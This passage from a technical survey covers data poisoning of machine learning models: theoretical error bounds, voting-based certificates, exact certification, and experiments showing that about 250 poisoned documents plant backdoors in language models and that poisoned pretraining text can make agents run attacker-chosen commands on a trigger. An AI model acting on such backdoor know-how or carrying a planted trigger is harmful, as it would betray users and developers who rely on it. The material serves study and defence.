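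A learner with enough data and computing power can match this bound. The true classifier disagrees only with the attacker's examples, a share of at most η, so the classifier with the fewest disagreements also disagrees with at most η of the data. Its mistakes on honest examples are part of that share, so its error is at most η/(1 − η). With one bad example in a thousand, that is about 0.1%, however rich the class of classifiers. (The error of filtered averages is similarly independent of the dimension.)

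### Attackers with a target

An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as whether a bank's model approves their loan. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the n training examples and the test case, including its correct label, and replaces up to ηn of the examples. The targeted error is the probability that such an attacker can make the learner misclassify a random test case. The attacker can poison the data differently for each test case, so a targeted error of 10% means that one case in ten is vulnerable to an attack designed for it, though a single poisoned dataset might cause far fewer mistakes.

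Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, showed that learning is still possible if the fraction of the data the attacker controls shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Their learner splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With a million examples, of which the attacker can replace 1,000, the basic version uses about 32,000 parts of 32 examples each, so the attacker can affect only about 3% of the parts. With more data, the parts get larger and the attacker can affect a smaller fraction of them.

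By contrast, Gao and colleagues give an example in which the attacker's share η stays fixed and the attack succeeds. The honest inputs lie on two parallel circles in three-dimensional space, one for each class, with a plane separating them. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the changed data perfectly, so a learner accurate enough to fit the labels on so short an arc will learn the false ones. For any fixed η, however small, every learner whose error on clean data goes to zero eventually gets nearly every target wrong.

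In their experiments, too, methods with high ordinary accuracy tended to be more vulnerable. The methods tested ranged from nearest neighbours to convolutional networks. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, did not help.

### The optimal rate when a perfect classifier exists

A learner can avoid this failure by ignoring details small enough for the attacker to fake. How much it must give up depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. From here on, d stands for the VC dimension rather than the number of parameters. For classifiers that take the sign of a weighted sum of ten inputs, d = 10.

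Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that if some classifier in the class is perfect, the best achievable targeted error is of order dη. Their learner also votes, but it chooses the size of the parts to suit η:

1. Split the data into about 7ηn parts of at least 1/(7η) examples each. The attacker can reach at most ηn parts, which after rounding is at most a sixth of them.
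2. Train a classifier on each part. A known algorithm has an expected error of at most d/(k + 1) after k clean examples, so before the attack each classifier gets the test case wrong with probability at most 7ηd.
3. Take a majority vote. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the original classifiers are wrong is at most 6 · 7ηd = 42ηd. Otherwise, even after the attack, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong.

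No classifier in the vote learns from more than roughly 1/(7η) examples, however large the dataset, so the error on clean data doesn't go to zero. This is why the result doesn't contradict the one about circles. (The Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes a similar trade-off for learning in general, between how many examples a task needs and how many bad ones it can tolerate.)

For the lower bound, take d points that the class can label in every way. Make one of them common, give each of the others a probability of η/2, and choose all the labels by coin flips. The test case is one of the rare points with probability η(d − 1)/2. Such a point appears ηn/2 times in the training data on average, so with probability at least 1/2 it appears at most ηn times, and the attacker can then relabel every copy. The other points reveal nothing about its label, which leaves the learner guessing. Multiplying the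 three factors gives a targeted error of at least η(d − 1)/8. (Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to optimise their constants, and state the weaker bound of ηd/32, up to a maximum of 1%.)

### Why learners need randomness when no classifier is perfect

In practice, usually no classifier is perfect, because labels are noisy or the class of classifiers is too simple. The natural aim is then a small excess error, which is the targeted error minus the error of the best classifier in the class. Hanneke and colleagues showed that no deterministic learner can guarantee a small excess error.

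An attacker can cause a mistake on a chosen test case by changing few training examples because of concentration of measure, a property of collections of many independent random items. If a set of possible datasets has a reasonable probability, changing on the order of √n of the n examples in nearly any dataset can turn it into a member of that set. Saeed Mahloujifar, Dimitrios Diochnos and Mohammad Mahmoody used this in 2019 to derive poisoning attacks on any learning algorithm. Suppose training on a million honest examples leads to a mistake on a particular test case 1% of the time. Standard inequalities imply that an attacker who replaces about 3,000 examples, or 0.3%, can cause that mistake 99% of the time, even if every replacement has a correct label.

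The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist, but not that they are easy to find. It also applies only to mistakes that honest data would cause reasonably often. Hanneke and colleagues point out that work on amplifying such errors doesn't establish what fraction of test cases is vulnerable. Voting over many small parts makes mistakes on most test cases extremely rare when the data is honest, which is how the learner of Gao and colleagues can tolerate a budget of √n.

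Suppose a deterministic learner sees n tosses of a biased coin and has to predict the next one. As the coin's probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner answers "heads" also rises continuously from 0 to 1, unless the learner fails on a coin that always lands the same way. So for some coin, the learner answers "heads" exactly half the time. If n is a million, an attacker can get either answer from 99% of that coin's datasets by changing about 2,100 tosses. An attacker who knows the next toss can then make the learner wrong nearly every time, whereas always guessing the likelier side would be wrong at most half the time.

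Hanneke and colleagues found a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best classifier's error, plus a term of order dη, and showed that the constant must be at least 2. If the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, the guarantee therefore allows an error of at least 60%, which is worse than flipping a coin.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that randomised learners can do better. The best excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For a finite class of M classifiers, the learner picks classifier h with probability proportional to

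e^(−t·L(h)), with t = √(ln M / η)

where L(h) is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong. An attacker can change each L(h) by at most η, so the probability of picking any given classifier changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). With 1,000 classifiers and one bad example in a million, that is a change of about half a per cent. The same selection rule is a standard tool in differential privacy, and the bound works like group privacy for all ηn bad examples at once. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite set of representative classifiers.

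The lower bound again uses coins. If the probability of heads is 1/2 + √η, the learner must nearly always answer "heads", or its excess error will already be of order √η without an attack. At 1/2 − √η, it must nearly always answer "tails". The learner must therefore switch almost completely from one answer to the other over a range of 2√η. This range contains about 1/√η steps of width 2η, so on at least one step the probability of answering "heads" must change by about √η. If the coin's probability of heads lies in the middle of that step, an attacker can shift the data to whichever end makes the learner more likely to mispredict the next toss. With d coins, each supplies only n/d of the tosses, so the attacker can change a fraction dη of the target coin's tosses, and √η becomes √(dη). More data doesn't help, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the excess error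 is of this order for infinitely many dataset sizes.

The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. Chornomaz and colleagues have it draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and answer 1 if r is at most the probability with which the original randomised learner would have answered 1. If the best attack can lower that probability from 70% to 68%, it changes the answer only when r lies between 0.68 and 0.70. An attacker who sees r knows whether the attack will work, but can't make it work more often. Randomness still helps because the learner draws its threshold r independently of the data, whereas a deterministic learner has a fixed threshold and the worst-case data lie exactly there.

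### What the bounds say about large networks

The table applies these results to d = 10 and η = 0.001, assuming a large dataset.

| Setting | Order of the error | Proved lower bound | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target, perfect classifier exists | η | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Target, perfect classifier exists | dη | 0.11% | 42% |
| Target, no perfect classifier (excess error) | √(dη) | 0.28% | none below 100% |

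The rates are known, but the constants are so loose that the upper bound in the last row drops below 100% only when η is less than about one in 2.3 million. The voting learner's guarantee applies to a vote, which isn't itself a linear classifier. Hanneke and colleagues can convert the vote into a linear classifier, but the error bound then grows as d³η, which makes it useless here.

If η stays at 0.001, the upper bound of 42ηd exceeds 100% at d = 24 and guarantees nothing for larger d. A better proof might extend the range of d with a useful guarantee, but not beyond about 2,000. By the lower-bound argument, once d reaches 2,001, every learner has a targeted error of at least 25% on some distribution.

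Large networks are far past this point. If a network can fit any labels on a million training images, its VC dimension is at least a million by definition. The worst case would then be a million equally likely, unrelated inputs with arbitrary labels. In a dataset of a billion examples, each input appears about 1,000 times, so without an attacker, a learner could get every label right. An attacker who can change 2,000 examples, or two in a million, could relabel every copy of almost any chosen input, leaving the learner to guess its label.

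Real data are more favourable to the defender, because photographs of stop signs resemble one another and an attacker can't relabel them all. The theorem therefore doesn't show that real networks are this fragile, but it implies that any useful guarantee for a large network must use some property of the data or the training method, not the VC dimension alone.

### Predictions with a guarantee attached

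*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that outputs each label with a level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true classifier is in the learner's hypothesis class and the attacker changed at most a fraction η of the data. This guarantee is stronger than a poisoning certificate, which can be issued for a wrong prediction. An attacker can still make the learner abstain.

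Suppose there are 10,000 training emails. The best classifier that calls a new email spam gets 20 of them wrong, and the best one that calls it legitimate gets 150 wrong. If the new email were legitimate, the true classifier would disagree with at least 150 training labels, and the attacker would have to have changed all of those emails. The new email is therefore spam as long as the attacker changed at most 149 training emails.

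Balcan and colleagues proved that this method is optimal. It can guarantee a label at level η against every permitted attack exactly when every classifier that differs from the true one on at most a 2η fraction of the clean sample gives the test case the same label. If one of these classifiers labels it differently from the true one, the attacker can relabel half of the examples on which the two differ, and both then fit the altered data equally well.

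For linear classifiers and inputs spread evenly over a ball, the learner's prediction is uncertain for at most a fraction π√d(2η + 0.001) of cases, given enough data. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, that is about 3%, compared with 42% under the general bound, so knowing the distribution of the data can make an otherwise almost meaningless guarantee useful.

Computing the levels can be hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip before some linear classifier fits the data and gives the test case the label the attacker wants. This is essentially the number 150 in the spam example. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead. In one dataset with thousands of handwritten digits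 for training, they found that flipping two labels was enough to get a 0 classified as a 4.

The method also fails for very flexible classes. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, note that the learner must abstain when two classifiers in the class fit the training data perfectly but disagree about a test case. With a network that can fit any labels on its training set plus one more image, the learner would therefore abstain on every new image, even if nobody had tampered with the data. Blum and Saless propose a regularised definition under which such classes can still give meaningful guarantees.

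## Certificates from voting among separately trained models

Voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data can also give a guarantee for each individual prediction. The larger the winning answer's lead in votes, the more examples an attacker must poison to overturn it. This guarantee holds for any data distribution and doesn't depend on the VC dimension, so it applies to neural networks of any size. However, each classifier is less accurate because it learns from only a small part of the data.

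### Half the gap between first and second place

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the version on which most later work builds:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example itself. The remainder after dividing it by k decides which of k parts the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
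2. Train one model on each part. The same part must always produce the same model, so the algorithm sorts the examples and fixes the random seed.
3. Show the new input to all k models and count the votes for each class.
4. Output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

If the algorithm dealt out the examples like cards instead of hashing them, one inserted example would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. With a hash, inserting or deleting an example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. (This also lets an operator delete an example exactly by retraining a single model.)

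The certificate follows in a few lines. Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for some rival c′. The worst thing a changed vote can do is to move from c to c′, which reduces the gap by 2. After r insertions or deletions, the gap is therefore still at least n_c − n_c′ − 2r. The winner keeps its place if this is positive, or if it is zero and c comes before c′ in the list. So the prediction can't change to c′ as long as r is at most

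⌊(n_c − n_c′ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if c′ comes first in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The certificate is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 160 votes for "stop sign", 60 for "speed limit" and the other 30 scattered. Changing 50 votes could close the gap of 100 and produce a tie at 110. If "stop sign" comes first in the list, it wins the tie and the certificate is 50. If "speed limit" comes first, the certificate is 49. Replacing an example means deleting one and inserting another, possibly in different parts, so each replacement counts as two changes and the certificate of 50 covers 25 replaced examples.

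The proof holds even if the attacker puts every poisoned example in a different part and completely controls a model with each one, so the hash function doesn't have to be secret. The defender doesn't need a clean dataset to compute the certificate. If the available data produce a certificate of 50, every dataset within 50 insertions or deletions of them leads to the same prediction, including the clean one if the attacker made at most 50 such changes.

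### What the certificates cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which covers 43 kinds of German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
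|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Good networks trained on all the data exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST and the traffic signs, and 95% on CIFAR-10. Voting therefore loses a few points of accuracy on MNIST and about 25 on CIFAR-10. The certificate covers 0.8% of the training set on MNIST but only 0.02% on CIFAR-10, or four replaced images out of 50,000.

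More models don't always help. With k models, a certificate can't exceed k/2, so going from 50 to 250 models on CIFAR-10 raises the maximum from 25 to 125. But each of the 250 models is trained on only 200 images and is usually wrong, which reduces the typical vote gap. With 1,000 models, the vote classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly even without an attack.

The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then safely learn what the images look like from the whole dataset and needs its own part only for the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models with 50 labels each reached 89% accuracy, and the certificate for half the test images covered 392 flipped labels. In the extreme case, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, Levine and Feizi sorted the 13,007 training images into two clusters without looking at the labels and gave each model a single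 label. The vote was right for 95.5% of test images, and for all of these the certificate covered 5,952 flipped labels, or 46% of the training set.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a method that gives larger certificates at the same accuracy. The original proof assumes that every vote the attacker captures had been for the winner. Finite Aggregation splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd models on d parts each, so each model still learns from 1/k of the data, but each example influences d models. A poisoned example can capture all d of their votes, which is the same share of the total as before. However, these models rarely agree completely, so the captured votes had rarely all been for the winner.

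With d = 32, for example, 20 of the 32 models might vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other classes. Capturing all 32 reduces the gap by 2 · 20 + 4 = 44 votes, while the original proof allows for a reduction of 64. The new certificate adds up these reductions for the parts where poisoning would do the most damage.

The gains are modest. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the share of test images classified correctly and certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. On MNIST, the share certified against 300 changes rose from 77.1% to 80.2%, and on the traffic signs the largest gain was 4.8 points. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same. But the defender has to train 32 times as many models, or 38,400 for MNIST.

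These figures allow the attacker to poison the data differently for each test image. Wang and colleagues also computed how many images a single poisoned dataset could affect. For one inserted or deleted example on CIFAR-10, the original method with 50 models keeps at least 68.8% of predictions correct, compared with 67.9% when each image is certified separately, so the distinction makes little difference, at least for an attack this small.

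### The test on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the original method on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and divided into 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5% of test images correctly, three voting models 35.9%, and 16 voting models 18.3%. Using 16 models thus loses about two thirds of the single model's accuracy, and even a unanimous vote among them certifies a prediction against at most eight inserted or deleted training images.

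Accuracy fell much less on easier tasks. When the correct class only has to be among a hundred guesses, accuracy falls from 97.0% with a single model to 92.7% with three voting models. Computing time was also less of a problem than people had assumed. Wang and Feizi made the models narrower as their number grew, so training 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model, but classifying the test images took almost six times as long.

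In practice, the vote stopped some attacks far larger than its certificates covered. In one test, a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned training images worked 67% of the time against the single model and 0.35% of the time against 16 voting models. But a backdoor with a 16-by-16-pixel trigger and 384 poisoned images worked at least 97% of the time against both.

Wang and Feizi attribute the protection to a threshold number of poisoned images, below which a model doesn't learn the backdoor. Each of the 16 models gets the same percentage of poisoned images as the single model but only a sixteenth of the number. If this holds more widely, as a later experiment with 250 poisoned documents suggests for language models, an attacker would need many times more poison to win a vote than to backdoor a single model. But nobody has proved that such a threshold exists, and the results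 with the larger trigger show that it can be low.

### How much poison any defence could tolerate

Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of voters by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses the same ratio to propose a limit on all defences. Roughly, if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones.

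The precise statement concerns a single input. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the input its most likely label with at least a fixed probability, such as 75%. Then for every learner and every training set size N, an attacker who changes on average at most a constant times N/n examples can reduce the probability of that label to the level of random guessing. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and delete examples. Intuitively, if the dataset contains N/n poisoned examples, n examples drawn at random include one of them on average, so a learner can't count on getting as many clean examples as it needs.

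If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. The defender splits the N training examples into groups of n and trains the best learner on each group, which produces N/n models. Each model is right with a fixed probability, so the vote gap and the certificate are both fixed fractions of N/n. For example, a million training examples with n = 1,000 give 1,000 models. If 70% of them are right and the rest all make the same mistake, the gap is 400 and the certificate is about 200. The conjectured limit for any defence is 1,000, up to a constant factor.

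Wang and colleagues prove bounds that fit the conjecture in three cases:

- The examples fall into k recognisable groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k examples, and an attacker succeeds by poisoning a fraction of order 1/k.
- There are m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise the label of each one. This takes on the order of m examples, and poisoning a fraction of order 1/m is enough.
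- The examples come from k classes, each a round Gaussian cloud. A number Δ between 0 and 1 measures how much closer the input is to the centre of its own class than to the next one. Learning takes at least on the order of k/Δ examples, and poisoning a fraction of order Δ/k is enough.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible data distributions call for different answers, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make N examples from one look exactly like N examples from the other by changing δN of them on average.

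However, 1/δ is only a lower bound on n, and with noisy labels a learner can need as many as 1/δ² examples. For example, a learner needs about 1,100 tosses to identify, with 75% probability, the likelier side of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. With a million tosses, the conjecture therefore puts the limit at about 900 poisoned tosses, times some constant. But a learner that takes the majority of all million tosses fails only if the attacker reverses thousands of them. The mismatch grows without bound as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant can fix it. The conjecture therefore can't hold as stated for very noisy labels, and voting among small groups is far from optimal there. The Gaussian case has the same problem when Δ is small. The objection probably matters much less for clear photographs with reliable labels.

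The conjecture also implies that a learner that needs less data makes a better defence. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which adds automatically altered copies of the training images. A model then needed half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. This allowed them to use more voters, which roughly doubled the certified attack size on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy. The prospects are worse for a model that needs nearly all its data to perform well, as on ImageNet, because N/n is then close to 1.

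### Voting on text, one token at a time

A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each choice affects all later ones. A vote on whole answers would often have no clear winner because the models would phrase the same content differently. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, a paper from February 2026, therefore have the models vote on each token:

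1. Split the training data into parts, and train a separate copy of the language model on each.
2. Give all the models the same prompt, and let each vote for the next token.
3. Add the winning token to the text, and give the extended text to every model for the next vote.

Stability, one of the two certified properties, means that the attacker can't change any token of an answer. An answer's stability certificate is the smallest certificate of any of its tokens. The smallest is enough because, if the attacker can't change the first token, all models vote on the second token from the same text as they would without the attack. If the attacker can't change the second token either, the same is true for the third, and so on.

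Stability is often more than a user needs, because it also rules out harmless rewording. Validity means that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 9 votes, "I" gets 8, and "Sure", which would begin a harmful answer, gets 1. Changing a single vote could replace "Sorry" with "I". To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both leading words. Changing five votes produces at best a three-way tie at 6, while changing six is enough for "Sure" to win outright. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number for any target token.

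Their largest test used a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 parts of 100 each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, on each part. The copies' combined vote chose the right tool in 67% of test cases, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool was called. With 500 models voting, this number can't exceed 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous in that case.

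The 500 copies agree so well partly because they all start from the same pretrained model. This is also the certificate's main limitation, because it covers only the fine-tuning data, and poisoned text in the much larger pretraining dataset would influence every copy at once. A developer could extend the certificate to pretraining data only by pretraining separate models on separate data, which would be enormously expensive and would probably make each model worse.

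Voting also slows the response, from 0.3 to 150 seconds on one graphics processor, although a developer with enough hardware could run the models in parallel. Ghitu and Wicker made the vote about six times faster by fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest of the computation. But accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

A second set of tests used preference data, in which people mark the better of two replies. Developers use such data to train models to be helpful and harmless. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons into 20 parts, so no certificate could cover more than ten changes. The table shows the share of prompts for which the basic vote certified the first token.

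| Model | Parameters | First token can't change: 1 poisoned example | First token can't change: 9 poisoned examples | Harmful first token excluded: 1 poisoned example | Harmful first token excluded: 9 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 billion | 95% | 46% | 100% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 86% | 10% | 100% | 26% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 billion | 92% | 23% | 100% | 39% |

The stability guarantee ends within the first sentence of most answers. The certified part of an answer averaged about six tokens with one poisoned example and half a token or less with nine. A run-off between leading tokens raised the average for one poisoned example to about eight.

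Harmful outputs were easier to exclude. Ghitu and Wicker assumed, pessimistically, that the model had already written the beginning of a harmful reply, and checked whether an attacker could force the next token. The certificates held for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and for eight or nine tokens against nine examples. If a single poisoned dataset has to work on a batch of prompts, the average stays above 21 tokens even for nine poisoned examples, because the attacker's budget is divided among the prompts. However, a certificate against one harmful wording doesn't exclude another wording with the same meaning.

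Finally, they ran an existing attack that poisons 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. That is thousands of times more poisoned data than the certificates cover. Voting still reduced the attack's success rate in every comparison. The rate fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with 20 voters for OLMo and Tesla, and from 40.5% to 2.9% for Qwen and immigration. The attack wasn't designed to defeat a vote, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

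### Certifying a single training run

A developer who wants one ordinary model trained on all the data needs a different kind of certificate. Abstract Gradient Training, the method by Sosnin and colleagues that follows the whole training run, provides one. Its fastest version stores the lowest and highest possible values of each parameter. At each step, it calculates how much the gradient could vary, given the parameter values that earlier poisoning could have produced and the poisoned examples that could be in the current batch. It then widens the intervals accordingly.

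The intervals tend to grow much faster than the true range of outcomes. For example, if a model has one parameter θ whose gradient equals θ, each training step with a step size of 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.9. If poisoning could have put θ anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, the true range after one step is 1.71 to 1.89, narrower than before. Interval arithmetic treats θ and its gradient as independent, so it combines the lowest θ with the highest gradient and vice versa, and gets a wider range of 1.69 to 1.91. After 50 steps, the true range has shrunk to a width of about 0.001, while the computed interval is more than 23 wide.

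Sosnin and colleagues also describe tighter regions that account for how the parameters depend on one another, but these take far more computation. All versions assume that poisoning does not change the starting parameters, the order of the examples or settings such as the step size. The certificate therefore applies to a training run with a particular random seed, and a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate.

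Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, removed the looseness completely, but only for tiny problems. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Some variables can only be 0 or 1, for instance to record whether the attacker has changed a given example. A general-purpose solver then searches for solutions, each of which is an actual attack, and computes upper bounds on the damage any attack could do. The result is exact when the most damaging attack found does as much damage as the upper bound allows.

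The experiments used three datasets: 80 flowers with 4 measurements each, 320 diabetes patients with 10 each, and 100 artificial points in a plane. The model was a single linear layer, and the solver had an hour for each problem. On the artificial points, the solver could prove which attack was the worst only when at most five labels were flipped. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. For six or more flips, the solver produced only a valid upper bound on the damage.

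On all these problems, the earlier methods based on loose regions, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified an accuracy of 0%, which guarantees nothing. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in earlier work. In a small dataset, each poisoned example makes up a larger share of the average gradient, so the regions grow faster.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

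A faster solver would help, but Gupta and colleagues proved that the label-flipping problem for linear classifiers is NP-complete. No polynomial-time method can therefore solve every case exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Their proof translates a known hard problem into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a network is a set of points such that every link has at least one end in the set, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The translation gives every point i of the network a weight wᵢ, and adds one extra weight u. The training data and the target are then as follows (the argument requires classifiers without a constant term):

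- For each point i, there is a training example with score wᵢ and a negative label.
- For each link between i and j, there is a training example with score wᵢ + wⱼ + u and a positive label.
- The target has score u, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

If u is negative, a link's score can be positive only if wᵢ or wⱼ is positive. A positive weight contradicts the negative label of its point, so the attacker has to flip that label. The flipped points must therefore include at least one end of every link, and so form a vertex cover. (Flipping a link's label never saves a flip, because the attacker could flip one of its ends instead.) Conversely, every vertex cover gives a successful attack. The smallest number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, and a fast way to compute robustness would also solve the vertex cover problem.

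This applies to the worst case, and real datasets may be easier. Gupta and colleagues get useful lower bounds by splitting the data, though not for a vote. They compute the exact number of flips for each part and add the results. The sum can't exceed the true number, because an attack on the whole dataset must also succeed on each part. But it can be far too low, because a different classifier may fit each part, while the attacker needs one that fits them all.

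## Poisoned web text: what 250 documents can do to a language model

Whether a certificate is large enough to be useful depends on how much poison an attacker needs. For language models, researchers used to measure this as a share of the training data, which suggested that attacks become impractical as datasets grow. A tenth of a per cent of 260 billion tokens, for example, is 260 million tokens, a lot of text for an outsider to get into a training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the share hardly matters. In experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

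### The 72 models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

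The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a reader would have to choose from at each step, which is high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

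The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and learned the backdoor just as well. "Near-constant" is a fair but rough description of the threshold, because the experiments show only that it lies between 100 and 250 documents. It could have more than doubled from the smallest dataset to the largest without being detected, but a threshold proportional to the data would have risen 43-fold.

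Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. Its success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. For n training examples, β of them poisoned, the researchers fitted the formula

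success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

This implies that, for a fixed success rate, a hundredfold increase in data raises the required β by only about a sixth. Other formulas would reportedly fit the same range about as well. The number also depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, changing only the step size moved it from 20 to 90.

Clean data has a weak effect, plausibly because it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it rarely corrects what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training data.

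Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the German backdoor faded slowly as pretraining continued on clean text. In the fine-tuned Llama model, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia this training nearly eliminated it. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it as precisely.

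### From gibberish to commands

A backdoor could do far more harm than producing gibberish if the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, even if the developer's later training was clean.

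Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent by training it on example answers, then on human preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all without poisoned data. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was ordinary text that could occur in normal requests at a targeted organisation, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert anything after training.

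The main result is a 92.7% success rate for the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues gave the agent each test request 32 times and counted a success if at least one response contained the command. They argue that this measure suits a deployed agent because the agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table also gives the success rate for a single response. All figures are averages over three training runs.

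| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 responses | Single response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

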